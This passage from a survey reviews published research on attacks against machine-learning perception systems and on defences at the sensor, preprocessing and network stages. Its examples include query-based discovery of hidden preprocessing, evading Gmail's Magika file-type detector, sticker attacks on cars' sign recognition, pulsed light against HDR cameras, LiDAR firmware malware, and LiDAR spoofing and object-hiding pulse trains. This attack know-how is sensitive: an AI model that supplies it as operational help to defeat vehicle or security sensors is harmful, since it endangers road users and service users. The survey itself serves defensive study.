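The cropping calculation also predicts the result for nearest resizing, which discards most pixels and keeps the rest unaltered. The ratio of side lengths is 1024/224 = 4.57, and 4.57 × 3.6 = 16.5, exactly the measured value. But this agreement suggests that the headline comparison exaggerates the effect of resizing. An L2 norm adds up changes over all pixels, and the large image has 21 times as many pixels as the small one. A norm of 16.5 in the large image is therefore the same typical change per pixel as 3.6 in the small one, and the noise would look about equally strong to a person. Rounding doesn't change the image size, so the rise from 3.6 to 9.7 is a larger change per pixel and a real loss for the attacker.

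The paper's abstract states that attacks which account for preprocessing are as effective as attacks on the network alone. This is true for cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing but only partly true for several other steps. Bilinear resizing, for example, replaces neighbouring pixels with a weighted average. Even with perfect knowledge of the resizing, an attacker who wants to raise the average of four equally weighted pixels by 0.1 needs a change with an L2 norm of at least 0.2 (0.1 on each pixel).

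Chains of steps were even harder to attack. When the system resized, cropped and then strongly compressed each image, a targeted attack that ignored these steps needed an average change of 283.1. Accounting for the whole chain reduced this to 153.7, but the same attack needed only 19.1 against the network alone. A camera's ISP is also a chain, and most of its steps are neither crops nor simple resizes, so these results probably apply better to a camera than the cropping example does.

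### Identifying the preprocessor

An attacker has to find out what preprocessing a pipeline uses before allowing for it. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by guessing and checking. They first search for two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Both images are so close to the boundary between those labels that almost any further change that reaches the network is likely to alter one of the labels.

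The attacker next guesses a preprocessor and alters both images in ways that this preprocessor would remove. If the guess is right, the network receives the same input as before and both labels stay the same. Otherwise, some of the alteration will probably get through and change a label. Repeating the test with new alterations makes a wrong guess unlikely to go undetected.

Suppose the system crops to 224 pixels and the attacker guesses 240. They change only pixels outside the central 240, see that the labels stay the same, and conclude that the crop is no larger than 240. If they then guess 210, the altered pixels between 210 and 224 reach the network and a label probably changes. Each test halves the remaining range, so about eight rounds are enough for an image 256 pixels wide.

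The researchers tried the method on ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a public repository of models, where published settings let them check the answers. Finding a crop took 52 queries on average, including those for the initial pair, and finding a JPEG quality setting took 70. Finding a resize took 632 when any size from 200 to 800 pixels was possible, but 49 when the attacker considered only the sizes that several models share. The attacker makes these queries once and can reuse the answer for every later attack.

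The method works only if the true preprocessor is on the attacker's list of guesses. A manufacturer's proprietary ISP would not be on that list, so the attacker would have to imitate it from examples, as Phan and colleagues did. The method also requires control over individual pixel values, which someone holding a printed sign in front of a camera doesn't have.

### Hidden preprocessing in a mail service

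In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) probed Gmail's malware detection with Google's permission. Gmail identifies an attachment's file type, partly with a neural network called Magika, and sends the attachment to malware scanners that specialise in that type. Google had published Magika, and the researchers suspected that Gmail ran the published version. They sent several files through Gmail and saw that it behaved in the same way as that version.

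A few messages had thus given an outsider white-box access to this network. By changing 13 bytes, the researchers could make Magika misidentify a file in 90% of cases while keeping the file usable, so malware could end up at the wrong scanner. Gmail had other checks, and a malicious file got through all of them only under certain conditions.

Nasr and colleagues then examined what Google could gain by keeping parts of the system private. Attacks computed on one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes when the target had the same design but retrained, secret weights. Training more substitutes brought the attack close to its white-box strength.

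Google could also hide the preprocessing. Magika reads only three slices of a file, 1,536 bytes in total, and Google could keep their exact positions and lengths secret. Attacks from a single substitute then transferred much less often. An attacker with plenty of computing power could still raise the success rate above 90% by training thousands of substitutes, each with different slices. Sending probe files with their contents shifted by varying amounts and watching how Magika's output changed took less computation. This narrowed down the likely positions, and the attacker could then train substitutes for those alone.

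Slices, like crops and standard image sizes, have few plausible settings, so guessing them is practical. Nasr and colleagues responded by scrambling the network's input with a secret key, which has far more possible values. Google has since deployed this defence in Gmail. It is meant to stop attackers who lack the key, and the researchers acknowledge that someone with full access could still succeed.

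### An unknown face detector

Some attackers cannot query the system. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, measured how much a wrong guess about the preprocessing weakens such an attack. The attacker alters photographs so that a face recognition system no longer matches them to the person shown, as someone might do to protect their privacy. The attacker knows the recognition network, including its weights, but not which face detector crops the photographs or which method resizes them.

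Croft and colleagues tested three attacks with seven detectors on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. When the attacker and the system used the same detector, 99% to 100% of the altered photographs escaped a match. With different detectors, the figure fell as low as 22%. The lowest rates all came from systems that used the OpenCV detector, but attacks designed for OpenCV's crops succeeded at least 90% of the time against every other detector.

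The resizing method hardly mattered in Croft and colleagues' experiments. This is compatible with Sitawarin and colleagues' results, because their unaware attacker ignored resizing, while Croft and colleagues' attacker always included some resizing and at worst chose the wrong method.

An attacker who can't identify the detector can design the change to work with many detectors. Croft and colleagues computed each change over five randomly chosen detectors and four random resizings. Against a system that used OpenCV, this raised the success rate of one attack from 66% to 90%. The chosen detectors came from the same software library as the test systems, so the attack may work less well against an unfamiliar detector. The success rates are also probably somewhat too high, because the main tests reused the crop from the unaltered photograph. In practice, the alteration moves the detected face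 region slightly, and a separate test showed that this weakens the attack even when the attacker has chosen the right detector.

### Attacking through the sensor

Brendel and colleagues named autonomous cars as a target for decision-based attacks, since a car's behaviour reveals its decisions. But the attacks described so far all work on exact digital files. A physical attacker has to print a new pattern, mount it and drive past it for each query. At ten minutes per query, 10,000 queries would take about 70 days without a break. The light, distance and viewing angle also differ from one pass to the next, so the attacker can't be sure whether a new result comes from the new pattern or from a change in conditions.

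A physical attacker can often buy the same camera the car uses and photograph patterns with it thousands of times on a workbench. This doesn't give them the weights of the car's network, so they will usually design the patterns against a substitute network and depend on them also working on the car's.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs, designed without access to the system's internals, consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions. It described this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

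A later and broader test was much less favourable to attackers. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a network. The researchers computed each attack on two substitute networks, printed the results and drove four current car models past them at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign, each tried three times.

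In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two it failed every time, both involving the same car's stop-sign recognition. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers transferred them between networks. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands and they tested a single model from each of four.

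In these tests, the speed-limit displays came on only when the car was already passing the sign. After each pass, an attacker in the driver's seat therefore knows only whether the display showed the sign, not how close the attack came to working.

Wang and colleagues still discovered a hidden part of the design from outside. They put a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store a detected sign and its position until they have passed it, so a sticker has to hide the sign at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Storing signs helps an attack that makes the car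 detect a sign that isn't there, because the attack needs to work only once.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. They calculate that some earlier attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% would succeed at most 6.6% of the time against a system with such a memory, even if the attacker had white-box access. But the memory can't explain the whole pattern, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that the stickers fooled had it. Differences between the cars' networks and the substitutes, or in the cameras and their preprocessing, may matter just as much.

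### What real attackers do

It is unclear whether anyone outside research uses these methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small sample of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

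Their analysis of a 2021 contest also supports this. Participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Some companies also design their systems to reveal little to outsiders. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, in which the first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. The final result combines the output of several layers and arrives after a delay, so an attacker can't easily connect it to a particular change they made.

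This evidence has gaps. A page that fooled the phishing detector completely would not have been among its uncertain cases, and an incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. But they argue that defences which work only against attackers with limited knowledge are worth having, because such attackers are more common.

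More recent papers reach similar conclusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that outsiders can't normally query such systems and that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the most practical attack.

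Nasr and colleagues also know of very few real cases, and give the usual explanation that an adversarial example is rarely the easiest way to reach a goal. They present Gmail as an exception, because changing a few bytes was easier than disguising malware by hand. On the road, it is easier to remove a stop sign or cover it up. A computed sticker is useful mainly to someone who needs the sign to look normal to people while cars fail to detect it.

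## Where the attack enters and what each defence can reach

The entry point, where the attacker's change gets into the pipeline, is separate from what the attacker knows, and it limits which defences can detect the change. An attacker who has the complete design of a car's camera system, including the weights, may still only be able to put a sticker on a stop sign, while someone who knows nothing about the network can shine a lamp into the lens.

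Kühr and colleagues record the two separately in a table that rates the risk of 38 published attacks on car cameras. They also record where each attack takes effect, which is often further along the pipeline than where it enters. They classify 32 of the 38 attacks as entering through the physical world, but 18 of those as taking effect in the sensor, the preprocessing or the driving software.

### Four entry points

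"Physical world" covers two situations that need different defences. In the first, the attacker changes the scene with a sticker, a printed picture, a specially shaped object or an image projected onto a sign, and the sensor records the altered scene correctly.

An attacker can also direct energy at the sensor so that its reading no longer matches the scene. Strong light can saturate a camera, sound can disturb a movable lens, and electromagnetic interference can add a false signal in the wiring.

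An attacker can also edit the data after digitisation. Kühr and colleagues describe an attack that feeds manipulated images into the connection between a camera and its computer. They rate its risk as low because it needs special hardware and several experts. Other systems accept digital data from outsiders by design. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a voice recognition service whose app does some preprocessing on the user's device. A user with a modified app can send the server any values they choose.

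The remaining entry point is compromised hardware or software. In the notation f(t(s(w))), an attacker who enters here replaces s, t or f with a different function, whereas the other attackers change the scene w or the data that pass between the stages.

Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, point out that someone who controls the data connection or the server may not need adversarial examples, because they could substitute a whole image or change the network's answer. The small computed patterns in adversarial examples work best when an attacker can edit the data directly, because no weather, distance or camera noise weakens them. They matter most, though, where the attacker's control is limited, as when a service accepts uploaded files but protects everything behind the upload. Gupta and Dasgupta assign defence of the connection and the server to network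 and IT security, mainly through encryption and access control.

### The coverage rule

A defence can respond only to changes made before the data reach it. A check on a microphone's electrical signal cannot detect a later edit to the sound file, but a defence in the network receives the effects of every earlier change.

Placing every defence as late as possible has a drawback, because each stage can discard evidence. Suppose that preprocessing t maps an attacked raw reading r′ and an ordinary reading r of some other scene to the same image, so that t(r′) = t(r). Any defence after t then receives identical data for both, and if it rejects the attacked image, it must reject the ordinary one too. Many-to-one preprocessing can therefore deprive the defender of information, although it also wastes a black-box attacker's queries.

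A late defence, such as a robust network, may give the right answer without recognising the attack. But if the attack has removed something from the data, like a pedestrian, the network can't reliably recover it.

The table applies the rule to one example for each combination of entry point and defence stage.

| Entry point | Defence at the sensor | Defence in preprocessing | Defence in the network |
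|---|---|---|---|
| Scene: a sticker on a sign | Finds no fault, because the light from the sticker is real | May blur a fine pattern, but leaves large shapes | Receives the sticker, and engineers can train it on similar ones |
| Physical channel: pulsed light aimed at a camera | Could measure the flicker directly | Can compare several exposures before merging them | May receive a dark picture that looks like an ordinary night scene |
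| Data after digitisation: an edited sound file | Cannot detect the edit, because the sensor's work is over | Can remove frequencies that a real recording would hardly contain | Receives the edited sound and may still name the right speaker |
| Compromised component: malware in a LiDAR unit | Might notice a light signal that activates the malware, but not the false points | Can test the points for unnatural spacing, which the malware can avoid | Can compare the points with camera images, if it gives the camera enough weight |

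### One raw image, four ISPs

Phan and colleagues measured how much a preprocessing stage can change an attack before it reaches the network. They displayed ImageNet photographs on a monitor, recorded them with a camera and kept the RAW images. They then added a faint computed pattern to each RAW file and passed the altered files through an ISP to an image classifier. The attack therefore enters after digitisation, but Kühr and colleagues list its entry point as the physical world. They also label it black-box, although the attacker had full access to the classifier.

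The experiment used two commercial ISP chips and two simple software ISPs, one that only demosaiced the image and one that also smoothed it. When the researchers designed a pattern for one ISP and ignored the rest, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label for 93.5% to 98.2% of images from that ISP. When they passed the same RAW files through the other ISPs, the classifier's error rate ranged from 14.5% to 94.3%.

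The two software ISPs show how processing can destroy a pattern. Patterns designed for the ISP with smoothing still caused errors 94.3% of the time on the ISP without it. Patterns designed for the ISP without smoothing caused errors only 40.4% of the time when smoothing was added. A pattern that survives smoothing probably doesn't depend on it, but a pattern designed without smoothing may contain fine detail that smoothing removes.

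Phan and colleagues next looked for patterns that would fool the classifier after one chosen ISP and leave its answers unchanged after the others. They searched for a small change δ to the RAW image r that minimised this sum:

L( f(t(r + δ)), y* ) + Σᵢ L( f(tᵢ(r + δ)), f(tᵢ(r)) )

- t is the ISP under attack, and each tᵢ is an ISP that the attacker wants to leave alone.
- f is the classifier, and y* is the wrong label that the attacker wants.
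- L is a loss that is low when the classifier's output is close to the desired output.

The first term pushes the attacked pipeline towards the wrong label. The others keep the remaining pipelines close to their original answers.

The researchers computed gradients through networks that imitated the ISP. These networks produced images that looked right, but the resulting attacks often failed on the real chip. The researchers solved this by altering the photographs they wanted to attack, running the altered versions through the real ISP, and training the imitation networks further on the results. An attacker copying this method therefore needs the same ISP, or at least the ability to run many images through it.

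The tuned patterns succeeded on 92.2% to 98.2% of images from the chosen ISP. With any other ISP, at most 4.8% of the images caused an error. The patterns often had a similar overall structure after processing, but only the chosen ISP's version affected the classifier. In one example, a chip suppressed the pattern in dark areas where the other ISPs kept it.

A manufacturer that tests one ISP therefore learns little about how the same classifier will behave behind another. A low error rate on an ISP that the attacker wasn't targeting doesn't make that ISP a good defence, because each of the four ISPs failed when it was the target. A defender may still be able to use the differences between ISPs, and Kühr and colleagues cite a defence that processes the raw image in more than one way.

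Phan and colleagues also attacked through the scene by displaying the pattern on the monitor. For this attack, they trained their imitation to cover the lens and sensor as well as the ISP. It succeeded about 90% of the time with the lens they targeted and less than 10% with another. They report on their project page that the attack succeeded 0.1% of the time when they ignored the camera's effect on the pattern and up to 95% when they modelled it. The monitor stood directly in front of a fixed camera, which favoured the attacker, and the pattern that accounted for the camera was also easier to see.

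### Traces of the stages an attacker skipped

Data that an attacker inserts late in a pipeline haven't passed through the earlier stages, which can reveal the attack. Travers and colleagues studied this effect in systems that identify people by voice. These systems convert the recording to a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time.

One of their checks uses a property of the Fourier transform, which splits a sound into frequencies. For any real sound wave, the transform gives two mirrored halves in which matching frequencies have equal strength. Most software discards one half, but the speaker recognition network Vggvox receives both. When the fast gradient sign method and PGD are applied directly to the spectrogram, they change the halves independently and break the symmetry. A single line of code detected all such attacks. An attacker who knows about the check can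 evade it by preserving the symmetry, though Travers and colleagues found that this takes a larger change and more computation.

A recording with 16,000 samples a second can represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate, but a filter in the converter strongly weakens everything above about 7,000 Hz. An earlier attack on speech recognition put its changes between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz, where people hear them less well. The attack works on a digital file, but a real microphone system would have removed most of the change.

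Travers and colleagues adapted that attack to speaker recognition and tested it on 150 recordings. After 1,000 rounds of the attack, the network identified 31.3% of the speakers correctly. Filtering out frequencies above 7,000 Hz before identification raised this to 79.3%, and lowering the limit to 6,500 Hz raised it to 92%. The filter could act on the attacker's edit because it came later in the pipeline, and it worked by repeating a restriction that the attacker had bypassed. But the attack didn't take the filter into account. An attacker who did could use lower frequencies, though the change would be more audible.

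The researchers then built a white-box attack designed to fool the network while keeping the change to the spectrogram small. When accuracy had fallen to 40%, the spectrogram had changed half as much as under an ordinary attack, while the sound had changed 1.25 times as much. An attacker can therefore move the change from a stage the defender watches to one they don't. This was harder for an attacker who couldn't see inside the pipeline, because an imitation of the pipeline then has to match its intermediate stages as well as its final answer.

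Preprocessing can also uncover evidence of an attack that was hard to find earlier in the pipeline. In one known attack, noise hides a spoken command from human listeners, and the system's own filter removes the noise before the command reaches the network. Travers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, turning the filtered spectrogram back into sound so that a person could hear the command without the noise.

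### Interference that passes through the ISP

Electromagnetic interference is harder to place in the table because the same kind of equipment can affect different stages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, explain that a cable or circuit can act as an unintended antenna and add an outside signal to the one it carries. Earlier attacks on CMOS sensors, the most common type, caused purple stripes by making the camera lose packets of data on the way to the computer. The interference entered through the air but damaged data the sensor had already digitised.

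Zhang and colleagues instead produced semi-transparent bands of red, green and blue, without any packet loss. They think the signal reached the sensor's pixels before digitisation, but have not established the mechanism. If they are right, a check for missing packets would detect the purple stripes but not the coloured bands, which arrive in a complete and correctly formatted image.

The ISP didn't remove the bands. The researchers recorded 93 street scenes from a screen, with and without interference, and ran six object detectors on the images. One detector from the YOLO family found 71.9% of the labelled objects without interference and 51.3% with it. For Faster R-CNN, which has a different design, the share fell only from 74.2% to 73.5%, although its overall detection score fell more clearly. The choice of detector evidently affects how much damage the interference does, but it can't prevent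 the interference.

These results come from one type of camera, with the antenna a few centimetres from its cable. Zhang and colleagues did not test any defence. The bands are plainly visible, so a detector later in the pipeline might learn to recognise them. A circuit at the sensor could check for the injected signal itself.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras merge several exposures of different lengths into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. Kühr and colleagues proposed HDR as a defence against attackers who blind a camera with strong light. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) shows that pulsed light can turn the merging step into a weakness. If a pulse falls mostly within one exposure, the camera merges exposures that give conflicting measurements of the scene's brightness.

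Merging the exposures can hide an attack, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the long exposure lasts eight times as long as the short one, and a pixel reads 10 in the short exposure and 80 in the long one. Dividing 80 by 8 gives 10, which matches the short reading. A pulse then raises the long reading to 200, which becomes 25 after the division, and a camera that averages the two values outputs 17.5. A brighter scene without any attack could give readings of 17.5 and 140, which also produce an output of 17.5. The merged output is therefore the same in both cases, and the mismatch between 10 and 25 can be seen only before merging.

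Real cameras merge exposures in more complicated ways, and the attack can make their pictures darker. Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras in dim light without access to their internal processing, comparing the pulsed light with steady light and with flashes at random frequencies. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker under the pulsed light than under steady light, and about a quarter were at least 80% darker than under random flashes. On a Wyze security camera, about a third of frames were that much darker in both comparisons. The Wyze camera's picture also became slightly darker than with no added light, which simple glare would not explain.

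Several other cameras mainly produced brighter pictures. In a camera without HDR, 27% to 30% of frames also lost at least half their brightness, though they rarely lost 80%. Merging exposures is therefore probably not the only cause, but the researchers could not confirm this because they could not inspect the separate exposures in the commercial cameras. The attack also depends on darkness, because brightness changed by less than about 8% in simulated daylight.

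They also pointed the light at the camera of a parked car running OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. With an object in front of the car, the display normally showed a blocked path in red, but under the pulsed light it showed no path. The researchers observed only the camera images and the display, so they could not tell whether the car would have braked.

One defence compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference and drops any exposure that differs too much. In 756 simulated night cases, the check found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median error in brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. But the simulated attack always corrupted only the long exposure, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who disturbs several exposures at once. The check also has to run before the exposures are merged, and many car cameras merge them on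 the sensor chip. A carmaker that receives only the merged image could not add the check later.

### Malware inside a LiDAR unit

The coverage rule assumes that a defender can rely on the stages the attacker hasn't touched. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) attacked a LiDAR unit from within by putting malware in its firmware, the software built into the device. The malware acts after the unit has processed its laser echoes but before it sends the resulting points to the vehicle. It stays inactive until the unit receives a short coded light signal, and can then add false points, remove real ones or stop the output.

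The signal activated the malware from up to 300 feet (about 90 metres) away and on a vehicle moving at about 35 miles per hour. In separate tests on an autonomous vehicle with ordinary production software, the malware caused an emergency stop, made the vehicle abandon its mission and hid a traffic barrel, which the vehicle then hit. Each result came from a single demonstration.

Countermeasures against LiDAR spoofing check for suspicious light arriving at the sensor. In this attack, the light carries only the activation code, in less than half a second, and the malware generates the false points without light. A filter after the LiDAR receives these points, but the malware can make them look natural. In one scene, the point density of a false person was within 5% of that of real pedestrians nearby. When the malware removes an object, the filter receives what looks like empty space and has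 no false points to examine.

The vehicle's cameras still captured the barrel, but combining their images with the LiDAR data did not prevent the collision. Hallyburton and Pajic could not inspect how the software weighed the two sensors, though the result suggests that it relied heavily on LiDAR for nearby obstacles. A system that gave the cameras more weight might have stopped the vehicle, but it would have been more vulnerable to attacks on the cameras.

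Hallyburton and Pajic recommend protecting the sensor's software before trying to filter its output. Secure boot and signed firmware can stop a device from running unauthorised code, and attestation lets the sensor prove to the vehicle's computer which code it is running. They measured none of these defences. The manufacturer's engineers helped them modify the firmware in a closed test, so the experiment doesn't show how difficult it would be for a criminal to do the same. If a supplier inserts malware before the manufacturer signs the firmware, the signature will be valid and attestation will confirm the infected code as approved.

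## Defences at the sensor

Secure boot and signed firmware can keep an attacker from replacing a sensor's software, but they don't stop someone at the roadside from sending false signals into a sensor that is working as designed. To defend against that attacker, designers can cover some pixels to get a reference reading, switch an emitter off at random moments, vary when it fires, mark its pulses, or compare the sensor's readings with those of another sensor.

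Which of these helps depends on the physical signal. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, describe two kinds of signal that a sensor can respond to but wasn't designed to measure. An out-of-range signal is of the intended physical kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as light that saturates a camera or ultrasound that moves a microphone's diaphragm. A cross-field signal is of a different physical kind. Laser light can produce false sound in a microphone, sound can disturb a gyroscope, and radio waves can add a voltage to a camera's wiring.

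A forged LiDAR pulse is infrared light at the wavelength the LiDAR uses, so no filter can remove it without also removing the real echoes. The receiver needs some other way to distinguish its own pulses from those of other sources.

### Filtering out-of-range signals

The obvious defence against a signal at the wrong frequency is a filter in front of the analog-to-digital converter. Without one, the converter can record a frequency that was never there, an effect called aliasing. At 16,000 samples a second, for example, a 17,000 Hz tone produces the same samples as a 1,000 Hz tone, so no later stage can tell them apart. Real filters weaken unwanted frequencies but don't remove them completely, so an attacker can compensate with a stronger signal.

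The filter also has to come before the component that distorts the signal. A diaphragm or an amplifier does not respond in perfect proportion to its input x. Xiao and colleagues describe the output as a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, and the squared term mixes frequencies. Two ultrasonic tones at 30,000 Hz and 31,000 Hz therefore also produce a tone at the difference, 1,000 Hz. A filter after the amplifier lets this tone through because it is in the audible range. If the diaphragm causes the distortion, any filter circuit comes too late, and only the microphone's housing can keep the ultrasound out.

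### Pixels that receive no light

Many image sensors include some pixels that are identical to the rest except that they sit under an opaque cover. The ISP uses their readings to set the black level. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses these dark pixels to detect electromagnetic interference. A dark pixel should register only a little electronic noise wherever the camera is pointing, whereas an ordinary pixel can't reveal interference on its own because its correct value depends on the scene.

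The check raises an alarm when a dark pixel's value exceeds a threshold θ. Without an attack, the value is just the noise n. If interference adds δ, the value becomes n + δ, and the attacker escapes notice only when n ≤ θ − δ. Let N(x) be the probability that the noise is at most x. An attacker who alters r rows of the image then avoids every alarm with probability

P = N(θ − δ)ʳ

provided that the noise in different rows is independent. If the attacker has a 90% chance of getting past each row, the chance falls to 12% for 20 rows and about 0.003% for 100.

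The exponent also raises the false alarm rate. Suppose a clean row causes a false alarm 1% of the time, and the camera reports an attack when any of 100 rows does. A clean image then has a 63% chance of causing a false alarm. The designer has to raise the threshold to prevent this, which makes weak interference more likely to go undetected.

In tests with several sensors, the best area under the ROC curve was 99.6%, which is the probability that the check scores a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The best equal error rate was 0.027, meaning that at one threshold the check missed 2.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean images. If that rate applies to single frames, a camera at 30 frames a second would give about 49 false alarms a minute, so a car would have to combine results from several frames before reacting.

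Zhang, Yang and colleagues use a formula to assess the check against an attacker who knows about it. This attacker also knows the sensor's data protocol and can generate any waveform. The formula gives reason to expect that altering many rows would be noticeable, but it assumes that the interference raises the dark pixels in every altered row. An attacker might try to interrupt the signal whenever the dark pixels could pick it up. The researchers argue that this is difficult because the sensor exposes neighbouring rows in overlapping turns, so a signal aimed at one row also affects the dark pixels of the next. Their laboratory tests used a plain sine wave and varied its strength, duration and direction, among other things, so they do not show how the check would perform against a signal designed to avoid the dark pixels.

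The check needs no new hardware, but it needs the dark pixels' values. A carmaker whose camera module subtracts the black level and discards those values could not add the check later. The check also detects only cross-field signals. It would miss the pulsed light that Domeke and colleagues aimed at HDR cameras, because that light never reaches the covered dark pixels.

### Challenge and response

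A dark pixel is useful because the designer knows what it should read. An active sensor, which emits a signal and measures what returns, can create a similar reference by switching off its emitter.

In ordinary challenge–response authentication, one device sends a random number and the other uses a shared secret to compute the reply. A wall or a pedestrian has no secret, and the sensor's designer can't know in advance what echo they will return. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues addressed this problem in 2015 with PyCRA, in which the sensor turns its emitter off at random moments and expects to receive no signal. Any signal that still arrives must come from another source. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) extended the scheme.

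The attacker can also receive the emitter's signal and try to stop transmitting whenever it stops. PyCRA relies on the attacker needing some time to notice the pause. *Attack Resilience and Recovery* includes a "confusion phase" intended to make each challenge harder to detect quickly.

*Sampling Race* (2016) exploited the defender's own delay between samples. The sensor's output is analog, but the system checks it only when it takes a sample. Suppose it samples every 10 microseconds, and the first sample after the emitter switches off comes 10 microseconds later. An attacker who stops within 3 microseconds leaves nothing for that sample to record. If the system sampled every microsecond, it would detect the false signal at least twice before the attacker reacted. Faster sampling therefore restores the defence, but an attacker with faster electronics can defeat it again.

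Travel time gives the attacker a further advantage when the distance to the object can vary. Sound takes about 20 milliseconds to reach an object 3.4 metres away and return, so an ultrasonic sensor with that range can receive real echoes for that long after it stops transmitting. It can't treat a signal in that period as proof of an attack, and an attacker who stops transmitting before the period ends goes undetected. The sensor also makes no useful measurements while its emitter is off, so the designer can't simply make the silences longer or more frequent.

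### Random timing and false objects

A LiDAR can draw a fresh random value for every shot and use it to change when the laser fires. Even a white-box attacker can't know this value in advance.

Early attacks, most of them on the Velodyne VLP-16, depended on the lidar firing its pulses on a fixed schedule. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that an attacker could detect one pulse, calculate when the next ones would leave, and send light timed to look like their echoes. The false points could appear closer to the car than the attacker's own equipment. A device that only repeats each pulse it receives can't do this, because its reply always arrives later than an echo from its own position would.

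Cao and colleagues first injected points in simple shapes, such as a false wall, but the Baidu Apollo driving software did not report an obstacle. They succeeded in about 75% of cases only after they used full knowledge of the software and its network to compute where to place the points.

Random timing disrupts such arrangements. A LiDAR calculates distance as

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between firing and receiving. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, and it has to go out and come back, so each nanosecond corresponds to about 15 cm of distance.

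Suppose an attacker wants to place a false point 30 metres away. They predict the next firing time and time their pulse to arrive 200 nanoseconds after it. But the LiDAR delays each shot by a random amount of up to 100 nanoseconds and measures the echo's travel time from the actual firing, so the false echo seems to arrive too early.

| Random delay of the shot | Time the LiDAR measures | Distance of the false point |
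|---|---|---|
| 0 ns | 200 ns | 30 m |
| 20 ns | 180 ns | 27 m |
| 50 ns | 150 ns | 22.5 m |
| 100 ns | 100 ns | 15 m |

The false points scatter over 15 metres of depth. A real surface at 30 metres still appears at 30 metres, because its echo returns 200 nanoseconds after the shot, however late the shot was. If the attacker sends 200 false echoes to form the back of a car, only about seven will fall within any given half-metre of depth (200 × 0.5/15 ≈ 6.7). The network is unlikely to detect a car from points spread this thinly.

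In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues attacked nine LiDAR models, whereas earlier studies had each used one. Their improved equipment could place more than 6,000 false points in chosen patterns, including the shapes of a car and a person. With that many points, the attacker no longer had to exploit a weakness in the network. But the attacker could choose the pattern on only one of the nine models, the VLP-16. Sato made a slightly broader claim to Newswise, that pattern injection works only on first-generation LiDARs (*Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*).

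### Why real objects can still disappear

The scattering of false points spoils an attempt to fake a car, but it doesn't stop an attacker from hiding a real object. After each shot, a LiDAR records returning light for a fixed period and usually reports the strongest peak. If the attacker sends a rapid train of strong pulses, spaced closer together than this period, at least one arrives in every period. The random delay changes which pulse arrives but can't prevent one from arriving. The LiDAR reports the attacker's pulse, and the point that should have marked a pedestrian appears at a random distance.

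Sato and colleagues' high-frequency removal attack removed more than 5,000 LiDAR points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars. An older removal attack, which had to synchronise with the LiDAR's firing, no longer worked on newer models. Sato and colleagues class high-frequency removal as black-box because it needs no information about the firing sequence. Keeping the firing times secret therefore does not defend against it.

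The researchers concluded that random timing and pulse fingerprinting, the other security feature of newer LiDARs, might be less effective than expected. They still recommended both for all future autonomous vehicles as a cheap way to improve resistance, IoT World Today reported in *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*. The recommendation is reasonable because a false obstacle can make a car brake sharply, and random timing makes false obstacles much harder to create.

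### Fingerprinted pulses

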